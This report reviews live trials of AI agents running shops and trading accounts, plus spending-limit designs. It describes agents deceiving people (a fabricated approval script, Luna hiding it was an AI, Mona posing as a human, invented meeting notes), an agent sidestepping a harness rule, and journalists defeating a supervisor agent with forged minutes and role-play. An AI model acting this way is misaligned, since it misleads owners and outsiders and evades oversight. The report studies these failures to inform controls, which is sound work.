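Anthropic and Andon Labs turned the vending business simulated in Vending-Bench into a real one in steps. An agent first ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, then a better-equipped version of the same shop, then a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave another agent a company card and a shop on a San Francisco street.

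| Trial | Model | What was real | What was simulated or held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend, phase one (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Goods, customers and their payments | Outgoing email, independent wholesalers, the power to pay |
| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The same, with shops in three cities | The power to pay |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom (late 2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Customers from outside the company, who tried to fool the agent | Any direct view of the stock, which a reporter loaded and logged |
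| Andon Market (from April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The public, a card, a lease and two employees | The legal role of employer, and some dealings over the lease and permits |

### An office shop with a stand-in wholesaler

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. The customers were Anthropic's staff, who paid real money for real goods. Claudius could look up products on the live web but couldn't contact outside suppliers. Its email tool sent no real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. A bad order could therefore lose the shop money without committing Anthropic to a deal with an outside company.

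Claudius lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what they cost. Its steepest loss came when it bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

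For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. An agent in a simulation could make the same mistake without anyone losing money. In a real shop, the payment might fail or go to a stranger with that account name. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, because it only restricts what the agent itself spends.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer worked for Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Telling an agent about a mistake is therefore a weak way to correct it. A rule in the harness that rejected discount codes would have kept blocking them after the conversation ended.

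The oddest episode ran from 31 March to 1 April 2025. Claudius reported discussing restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of an invented meeting in which the security team had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to running the shop.

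Anthropic doesn't know what set this off, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the agent's "email" ran through Slack. If this contributed, a measure that kept the agent away from outside suppliers also made it less reliable. The episode did little harm because Claudius couldn't act on its threat. With working email and a card, it might have hired a second restocking company.

### What a person at the checkout can catch

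By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents made the business decisions, and a person completed each purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly.

Having a person at the final step prevented some expensive mistakes. The harness showed the agent only customers' Slack names, so some customers created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to persuade the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to place it. Another customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, but a reviewer blocked it.

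This check didn't cover what the agents promised to customers. During a "happy hour", one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill, against $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether this was viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. The customers were office workers playing a game with the agent, so they had little reason to complain, but a member of the public might insist on the price.

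An agent can give a false account of how its purchases work, so asking it is no substitute for checking. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon basket, and that the script paused before the last click so that a person could approve the order. No such script existed, but the agent repeated the claim when challenged and listed the script's inputs. A developer who believed it would have relied on an approval step that didn't exist.

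### Better tools, with a person still paying

For phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a web browser, a customer database and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also instructed Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic considers the instruction one of the most effective changes. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London and put a second machine in San Francisco. Weeks in which the business lost money largely disappeared.

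Although a person still made every purchase, Claudius could commit the shop to a bad deal. An engineer asked it to fix a price now for onions to be bought in January. Claudius raised no objection, and Anthropic's supervising agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the two sides to settle the difference from the market price later. A person checking purchases would have missed this agreement, because nothing was being bought yet. The deal was dropped after another employee recognized that a 1958 US law bans such contracts in onions. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A business that gives an agent this much freedom needs someone to approve contracts, job offers and credit as well as purchases.

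### A supervisor built on the same model

The supervising agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on requests for leniency towards customers. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which reduced the shop's revenue. A developer who tracked only discounts would have missed this and concluded that supervision was working. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite the supervisor.

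Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents ran on the same model and so shared many of its weaknesses. Training had made both eager to help, which in a shop tends to mean giving customers what they ask for. If one agent judges a foolish offer reasonable, the other probably will too.

The chance that a bad decision gets through is the chance that the shop agent makes it multiplied by the chance that the supervisor then approves it. Suppose Claudius wrongly agrees to 10 requests in 100. A supervisor that misses one mistake in ten, whatever the mistake, lets one through. If the supervisor makes the same mistakes as Claudius, all ten get through, and the supervisor adds only cost and delay. To find out which case applies, a developer has to test the supervisor on requests that the shop agent has already wrongly agreed to.

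A supervisor built on a different model would probably make fewer of the same mistakes as the shop agent. It could still be misled if all its information came from the shop agent, so it also needs its own access to the sales records. Anthropic had more success with a second agent that did a different job. This agent, Clothius, designed custom clothing and other merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit.

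Ordinary software can do some of a supervisor agent's work better. In one message, Seymour Cash calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The same message told Claudius never to price anything below a 50% margin, but a customer could talk the agent out of following that instruction. A harness that rejected low prices would have applied the rule to every sale. It would also have needed rules for refunds and store credit, because the supervisor was most generous with those.

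Andon Labs uses separate language-model agents to supervise the shop agents at its machines by reading their messages and reporting misconduct. To save money, it shows these oversight agents only short, overlapping stretches of conversation, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. A reasoning model later reads longer stretches, but by then a customer may already have the goods.

### Customers who set out to win

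In mid-November 2025 the customers changed from Anthropic's staff to nearly 70 *Wall Street Journal* journalists. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine, describes the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. Stern stocked it herself, and customers were trusted to pay.

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced that everything was free for a day. When another reporter cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and then gave them away. It was soon down more than $1,000, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

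After a week, Anthropic switched to a version that used Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash as supervisor. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the first reporter came back with a forged document about the company's legal status and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

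One of Anthropic's staff had already convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. The newsroom trial showed that a customer could also remove the supervisor's authority by giving the agents more text to read, because that authority existed only in text. A forged document can't change a price rule in the harness, though it might fool a person into changing it.

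Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the long conversations had filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. An ordinary customer might therefore have found the agent harder to fool, though a thief could also send 140 messages.

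Andon Labs ran another trial with journalists before a conference in June 2026. About 25 people at *Fortune* asked an agent called Vendo to buy items for the attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a request that an editor had supported with a fake letter on hotel letterhead. This is only weak evidence of progress since the forged minutes, partly because Lichtenberg doesn't name the model. Vendo may also have refused because of the goods, without detecting the forgery, since Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items even in phase one.

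Vendo had more trouble with legitimate orders. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Agents in Vending-Bench had made a similar mistake when they recorded goods as delivered before they arrived. This kind of error had therefore already appeared in simulation, but the simulation didn't include customers who forged board minutes.

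### Andon Market

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, games and branded clothing. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Unlike Claudius, Luna could pay outsiders itself, and it used the card and a web connection to hire contractors. It also recruited two full-time workers.

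Andon Labs withheld some powers from Luna. People helped with the lease and permits, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports, and the company employs both workers, with guaranteed pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people handle the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian news item.

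Andon Labs told its agent, Luna, to make a profit and spend less than $100,000. If the card doesn't enforce that limit, it works only if Luna obeys it. Even an enforced limit wouldn't cap the company's total losses, because Andon Labs owes $270,000 in rent over three years however little Luna spends, unless it can end the lease early or find another tenant.

The shop has made sales but no profit. By late April it had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, citing Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In May, Observer reported monthly costs of roughly $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. At that rate, the shop loses $6,300 to $8,300 a month, so even an untouched $100,000 would run out in 12 to 16 months, less than halfway through the lease. The monthly figures are Luna's own estimates, and someone would need to check them against the bank's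 records. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the shop still had none four months after opening.

Several mistakes contributed to the losses. Scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, and Luna ordered too many candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report. A person approving Luna's purchases one at a time might have accepted most of them. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, says in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that the agent can do each task individually but may lack something strategic.

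The longer trial also exposed a failure that lasted months. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged training. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs eventually told the agent to look up its policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. An agent that loses track of a staff policy could also lose track of a budget rule or the deadline for returning faulty stock.

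Andon Labs has a second agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. Both Luna and Mona have also misled people outside the company. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to prioritise a human. Neither act cost money at the time, so no spending control would have caught it, but a licensing authority could take such deception seriously.

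In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company benefits from the attention, and Backlund told Observer that he wants to show how capable the agents are. But Andon Labs has also published many of its agents' failures, which a pure advertisement would leave out. The publicity is a bigger problem for interpreting the sales figures, because some customers come to see a shop run by an AI. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in the agent's name 13 days into the venture, acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. Early revenue may therefore overstate what the shop can earn later.

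### How much of the change came from the model

Claudius did better in phase two than in phase one, but Anthropic had changed the model, tools, instructions and management, and its staff had also grown tired of bargaining. The company says there was no clean break between the phases. It thinks the new procedures helped, which is plausible because the agent had lost money by quoting prices without research. To measure their effect, Anthropic would have had to run the same model without them.

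The newsroom gives a closer comparison because the same journalists dealt with both versions. But the model and the supervisor changed at the same time, and the journalists had a week of practice before they used the second version. The upgrade may have made the agent harder to fool, but not enough to stop customers like these journalists, who got everything free from both versions.

Andon Market differs from the office shops in almost every respect, so its losses don't show that Sonnet 4.6 is a worse shopkeeper than Sonnet 4.5. Rent alone is more than half of its monthly costs. Andon Labs plans to try new models in the shop as they appear, so if it becomes profitable next year, the cause could be a better model or more regular customers. There is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Lukas Petersson, the company's other founder, told Lichtenberg that he doubts humans could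 do much better than the agent at running Anthropic's vending machine, but he gave no figures for a machine run by a person.

The step up to a company card also came quickly. In August 2025 Andon Labs planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. Luna had its card less than eight months later. By then Claudius had become better at honest trade, which supports letting an agent buy ordinary stock, but the newsroom trial had shown that determined customers could still get everything for free. Andon Labs may reasonably expect fewer such customers in a neighbourhood shop with a worker at the counter, but a dishonest supplier could still try the same tricks by email.

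Andon Labs could separate the causes more cheaply at its vending machines than in a shop with a lease. In August 2025 it had seven machines and had used six models, but it reported sales only as a combined total. It could upgrade the model in one machine, leave another unchanged, and swap the two models after a few weeks to allow for differences between the offices. It could also show the forged board minutes to the old and new models many times each, with the same tools and instructions, and count how often each gives the goods away.

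## Trading agents with small funded accounts

Trading tests an agent faster than running a shop does. An agent can make hundreds of trades in a few weeks, and market prices soon show what each one gained or lost. Several groups have therefore given agents small accounts on live exchanges, and most have reported the results as profit or loss.

Whether an agent trades well is a separate question from whether it stays within its permissions, and a profit figure mixes the two. Suppose an owner lets an agent spend $1,000 on shares and forbids it to borrow. If the agent buys $1,000 of shares and they fall by half, it has performed badly but stayed within its permissions. If it borrows another $1,000 and the shares double, it has made its owner richer but exceeded its authority. The OpenAI model that spent someone else's test tokens exceeded its authority at almost no cost, while Luna ordered too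 many candles for Andon Market with a card it was allowed to use.

The remedies differ too. A limit in the harness can stop an agent from borrowing, but it can't make the agent choose better shares.

### Prediction Arena

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. If a contract costs 60 cents and the event has a 90% chance of happening, a buyer can expect to make 30 cents before fees. An agent whose estimates are no better than the market's can expect to lose what it pays in fees.

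*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each agent ran on a different model, but all had the same instructions and chose from the same 29 series of markets. From 9 February, the six models also traded with real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for any market. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received the latest prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could then search the web, make notes, and buy or sell without anyone overriding individual trades.

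| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return, four weeks | Polymarket trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

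The Kalshi accounts lost about $14,400 of their combined $60,000. The returns count each open position at the price the agent could have sold it for immediately, so an agent that paid 50 cents for a contract when buyers were offering 48 cents showed a loss at once.

Losses on Polymarket were much smaller, averaging 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their figures for each model imply a Kalshi loss of about 12% from 14 February to 9 March, which is still much larger than the Polymarket loss. The researchers can't tell whether the agents chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there. The agents also traded about a third as often as on Kalshi, and Grok 4.1 Fast avoided any loss by not trading.

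Between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions on Kalshi were in weather markets, so an agent that lost money on weather might do better at predicting elections. Grok 4.20 made money on 51.9% of its settled positions, the highest share, while Grok 4.1 Fast made money on only 15.4%. Agents that did more research didn't get better results.

A high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket and still lost money. This can happen if a trader pays too much for the winning contracts or sells others early at a loss. Someone who pays 90 cents for every contract has to win 90% of the time to break even.

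Grok 4.20's results also show how much an outcome can depend on when the trial ends. It had made 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi. In the main trial it was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 25 days, but finished down 20%. A developer who had stopped on 6 February could have reported two profitable live pilots and might have given the agent more money. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to skill and discipline instead of luck, but each model had only one main run, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

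The best return in the study was a 6.02% gain on Polymarket by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of four newer models that traded with pretend money for three days in March. Their accounts filled every order, while agents with real money often found nobody willing to trade at their price. Zhang and colleagues consider the three-day results preliminary and warn against comparing them with the live ones.

### What the limits could and couldn't stop

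The agents in Prediction Arena could not borrow, move money between accounts or send it to anyone else. They could use only approved tools for trading, web searches and notes. Before each trade, the harness checked that the agent could afford it, including fees, and that it would leave no more than 15% of the agent's account in that market. After each round of decisions, the harness compared its own records with the exchange's.

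Under these rules, each agent's maximum reachable loss on Kalshi, the most it could lose through the permissions it held, was its $10,000 balance. The 15% limit was meant to stop an agent from losing everything on one bet. The largest loss on a single settled position was $927.64, well below the $1,500 that the limit allows on a full account. The agents may have kept their bets small without needing the limit, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many trades the harness refused, so we can't tell.

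The limit applied to each market separately, so an agent could spread its whole account over seven markets that all depended on the same spell of cold weather. On 11 February, several of Grok 4.20's related positions settled against it at once, and its account fell from $10,195.81 to $9,278.80 in less than five and a half hours. Zhang and colleagues plan to add checks for related positions.

The agents could also keep trading no matter how much they had lost. Gemini 3 Pro's account never rose above its starting balance. It peaked at $9,980.83 within a day and then declined throughout the first phase of the trial, which ended on 14 February with the account down 25.3%. Every trade may have been within the limits, but a rule that paused the agent after a 10% loss would have let a person decide whether to continue.

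Web search also exposed the agents to manipulation, because someone could have planted a false forecast or a prompt injection on a page that an agent was likely to read. The ban on transfers would have kept the agent from sending its balance to the attacker, but the agent might still have bought overpriced contracts that the attacker wanted to sell. Zhang and colleagues report no such attack.

### Alpha Arena, where agents could borrow

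Nof1, a startup, let its agents take large risks in a contest called Alpha Arena. Its paper *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, written during the first season in autumn 2025, describes six agents with $10,000 each on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The agents received prices and other market figures but no news, and made a decision every two or three minutes without human help. They could also use leverage, which means borrowing to hold a position larger than the account.

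In one trade, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an account worth about $10,259 bought about $67,000 of exposure to bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by about 2.8% and the agent profited. A 5% fall would have cost it about a third of its account if the position had stayed open. The agent had planned to exit after a fall of about 1.5%, but such an exit limits the loss only if the sale goes through near the planned price.

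Two of the six agents finished the season in profit. According to the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max ended with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. These losses were heavier than any in Prediction Arena, which ran longer. Leverage probably contributed, but the two trials also used different models and markets.

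Nof1 later ran four contests in which eight models traded US technology shares, each with $10,000 per contest. The agents lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only six of 32 results, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests of a season that ended in December 2025. The details suggest that these were the same contests, in which case Grok 4.20 produced four of the six profitable results. A version of Grok 4.20 then lost 20% on Kalshi.

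A contest's winner may have made its profit by luck rather than skill. If eight agents each have an even chance of making a profit by luck, and their results are independent, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. Jim Moran, a blogger cited by ThinkAdvisor, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

Azhang told Bloomberg that language models need a sophisticated harness to have any chance of making money. He has an interest in making this claim because his company's business is a system for building trading agents. But Nof1's early tests showed that small changes to the harness affect an agent's trades. When the harness listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even with a note explaining the order. Early agents also traded so often that fees consumed their small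 gains, until Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades with an exit plan for each.

### From a user's instruction to a settled trade

The most detailed evidence on what a harness can do comes from a trading tournament on a blockchain called Base. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their own organisation, DX Research Group, built and ran. Over 21 days, 3,505 users funded agents with their own ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens based on jokes.

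All the agents ran on the same Qwen model. Users could change an agent's instructions, pause it or withdraw money it hadn't invested, but they couldn't choose ordinary trades themselves. Each trade passed through the same steps:

1. The user sets five sliders, including one for how often to trade and one for how much to spend. The user can also write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry. The blockchain stores these choices.
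2. About 12 to 15 times an hour, the harness reads the current settings and combines them with market prices, the agent's holdings and its recent decisions to form a prompt.
3. The model returns one tool call, which must be to buy, to sell or to observe without trading.
4. The harness checks the format of the call, the token, the balance, the size of the trade and the slippage, which is the difference between the expected price and the price the agent gets. It rejects any call that fails.
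5. The harness submits an accepted trade to the user's vault, a smart contract that holds the money. The contract lets the agent's operator swap tokens but not withdraw funds, change the settings or call other contracts.

The harness kept a linked record of each step, from the user's settings to the result on the blockchain. If a user complained about a trade, the developers could check whether the user's instructions were contradictory, the model had misread them, or the trade had simply turned out badly.

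The harness enforced only some of the user's choices. The trade-size slider changed what the model read, so the model could ignore it. The harness rejected any trade above a separate maximum amount, which users could set from 5% to 100%. Users could also accept slippage of up to 50%. A user who chose the loosest settings would have had little protection from a single bad trade.

Written strategies were also only text in the prompt, and the checks Barton and colleagues list do not include them. If a user wrote "never sell this token" and the agent sold it anyway, the sale could pass every check despite exceeding the authority the user meant to give.

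### Faults found before launch

The developers revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the tournament. To compare versions, they replayed 3,000 recorded situations with the same prices, holdings and user settings, changing only the prompt. They also ran about 2,000 agents at a time through many successive decisions in a test environment, because an agent that reads its own earlier decisions can repeat and reinforce a mistake. To estimate how often particular faults occurred, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by what had led each agent to trade, hold off or choose a particular amount.

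In one group of tests, the agents cited invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, told the agents that their past decisions weren't precedents, and forbade them to make up rules or thresholds. No spending limit would have caught the invented rules, because the agents were allowed to sell.

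The drop may overstate the improvement, because an agent's stated reasons for a decision aren't always its actual reasons. The new prompt forbade invented rules, so some agents may have stopped mentioning them while still selling for poor reasons.

The position of a sentence in the prompt could matter as much as its content. In one version of the prompt, the eighth paragraph stated that every trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning. When the developers moved that sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%. This is the best-controlled comparison, because the model, wording and market stayed the same.

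Agents also focused too much on fees, declining to trade because they read about the cost before they read about the market. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. After the developers put the fee beside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, that share fell below 10%.

The slider for trading activity briefly worked backwards, with agents trading in 8.3% of decisions at the highest setting and 10.7% at the middle setting. The developers had given each level a minimum percentage of decisions in which the agent should not trade. They meant these percentages as loose guidance, but the agents treated them as targets. Replacing the percentages with comparisons in words restored the intended order. This result is more convincing than the fall in invented rules because it measures what the agents did.

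In the most expensive misunderstanding, agents misread a tournament rule under which the organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When a token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated in a test, its price crashed, and agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours even though holding could have paid better. The developers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before mentioning the crash. The share of available money that agents invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

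Barton and colleagues count that rise as an improvement. It does show that the agents were less inclined to leave their money idle, which matters if users had asked them to trade. But putting more of an owner's savings into memecoins doesn't necessarily benefit the owner.

### What the live tournament added

The developers froze the prompt and the harness for all 21 days, so they couldn't correct faults as they appeared and had no second version to compare with the first. Barton and colleagues say their strongest causal evidence comes from the controlled tests before launch, and they describe the live findings on profits and herding as observations.

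On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They could not message each other, but they all read the same market data. Each purchase increased the trading volume that the next agents saw, which may have encouraged them to buy too. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, 438 sales went through, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

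A simulation with many agents can reveal rushes into popular tokens, which replaying single decisions can't. These rushes occurred in an earlier play-money tournament that the same group ran with 36,651 agents, and again in the live tournament, where users' money was at stake.

A limit on each agent doesn't prevent a rush to sell. If hundreds of agents each sell a permitted amount to the same pool, every sale lowers the price for the next. Users whose agents sell last can lose a lot even though no agent has broken a rule. The organiser could slow the rush by capping total sales per minute, but some users would then be stuck holding the token as its price fell.

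Barton and colleagues point out that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. This is weaker evidence against herding than it sounds, because even a period with 437 sales and one purchase would count.

The owners' slider settings changed how agents traded in the live tournament. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of decisions, and those at the highest in 16.8%. Depending on the trade-size setting, a typical purchase ranged from about 2% to about 95% of the agent's available ether, so an agent that spent 95% of its ether on one memecoin may have been following its owner's instructions.

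Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who told the agent to pick winners. The most successful active group was the 87 users who set sliders and strategies but never used the chat, though only 41% of them finished in profit. Clear instructions may have helped, but people who know when they want to sell may also be better traders.

Barton and colleagues don't report the agents' combined profit or loss. The agents traded about $20 million in total, so the 2.3% fee on each trade added up to roughly $460,000. Because only agents could trade, one agent's gain came largely from others' losses. The fees would therefore leave users as a group worse off unless the organisers returned enough of the money.

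### Measuring obedience as well as profit

To judge whether an agent stays within its permissions, an owner needs to know how often it attempts forbidden actions. Neither Prediction Arena nor the tournament gives a count. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid trades settled successfully, but this figure excludes calls the harness rejected, so an agent could repeatedly attempt forbidden trades without lowering it.

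Even a full count of rejected calls would miss an agent that finds a permitted way around a rule. Nof1 saw this while testing an early version of its harness, which let agents hold their positions no more than three times in a row. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then submitted a new trading plan, which broke the sequence, and went back to holding.

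This did no harm, and a rule that forces an agent to stop holding may be a bad one. But an agent could use the same approach to get around a $100 cap on each purchase by splitting a $1,000 order into ten. The owner would notice only by looking at the permitted purchases together.

A developer can test the harness and the agent separately before either handles much money. The developer can test the harness by sending it forbidden orders directly, without a model, and checking that it refuses every one. To test the agent, the developer can replay situations in which the most profitable trade would break a rule and count how often the agent attempts it. If the agent often tries and the harness always refuses, the money is safe for now, but the owner has good reason not to loosen the limits.

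## Budgets and spending limits

A spending limit caps a loss whether the agent misread a price, believed a forged document or ignored its instructions, which helps an owner who can't predict which of these will happen. But each type of limit caps something different, so an agent can stay within one while losing money in a way that another would have stopped.

### Types of limit

The simplest limit is the funded balance, the money the owner has made available to the agent. If a wallet holds $200 and the agent can't borrow money or refill the wallet, it can't spend more than $200. Fireblocks, a company that holds cryptocurrency for businesses, calls the balance a "hard ceiling" and tells customers to give each agent only a small working budget. This protects the rest of the owner's money even if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

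A per-transaction cap limits the size of each payment. It is good at catching errors such as a misplaced decimal point. With a cap of $50, an agent that tries to pay $3,500 for a $35 book gets an error. The cap does much less to limit the total spent through repeated payments. Fireblocks suggests a cap of $1 or less for agents that make tiny payments over x402, but an agent making one $1 payment a second could still spend $3,600 in an hour.

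A limit per period caps the total an agent can pay in an hour, a day or a month. It slows a loss, which gives somebody time to notice. The amount is hard to choose. A shop that spends $50 on most days and $2,000 before a holiday needs either a daily limit 40 times its usual spending or someone available to raise it.

An allowlist restricts whom the agent can pay, or which tokens and contracts it can use. It blocks a payment to a thief whose address isn't on the list. It doesn't check prices or quantities, so an agent could buy the same book 30 times from an approved shop. It also protects less when one entry, such as a large online marketplace, covers thousands of sellers.

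Owners of trading agents can also set a position limit, which caps how much of an account the agent can put into one asset or market. Prediction Arena used a 15% limit. A position limit doesn't stop a series of smaller losses.

### What enforces the limit

An owner can put a rule such as "spend no more than $500 a day" in the agent's prompt, the harness, the service that signs the agent's payments, or a smart contract. These options differ mainly in what it takes to bypass the limit.

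| Where the limit sits | What happens when the agent overspends | What defeats the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The model may notice and hold back | The model misreads or forgets the instruction, or a prompt injection contradicts it |
| Harness | The software returns an error and sends no payment | A bug, an agent that finds the credential and pays by another route, or an attacker who takes over the computer |
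| Signing service or card issuer | The service refuses to sign, or the issuer declines the charge | A rule that is too loose, a person who can change the rules, or a second wallet or card |
| Smart contract | The blockchain rejects the transaction | A bug in the contract, or a stolen key that can change its settings |

An agent can ignore a limit that is set only in its prompt. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of tasty-agent, an open-source program that connects a language model to the broker tastytrade. Its only confirmation requirement is an instruction to the model, so the tool that places orders will execute a trade on the first call, even if nobody has confirmed it.

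A limit in the harness is much stronger, but only if the harness applies it to every order. Webull, another broker, publishes software that lets agents trade through its accounts. Wang and Saxena found that the code includes limits on the size and value of orders, but that its checks for options orders never apply them. An owner who saw those settings might reasonably assume they covered every order.

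If the harness runs on the agent's own computer, an agent that can write programs may find the payment credential and use it directly. Fireblocks avoids this by keeping the signing key itself. The agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks refuses if the payment breaks the owner's rules. Fireblocks's software for x402 payments has no spending limit of its own. The agent checks by default that the wallet holds enough money, but Fireblocks warns that without a rule, a funded wallet will pay whatever the seller quotes.

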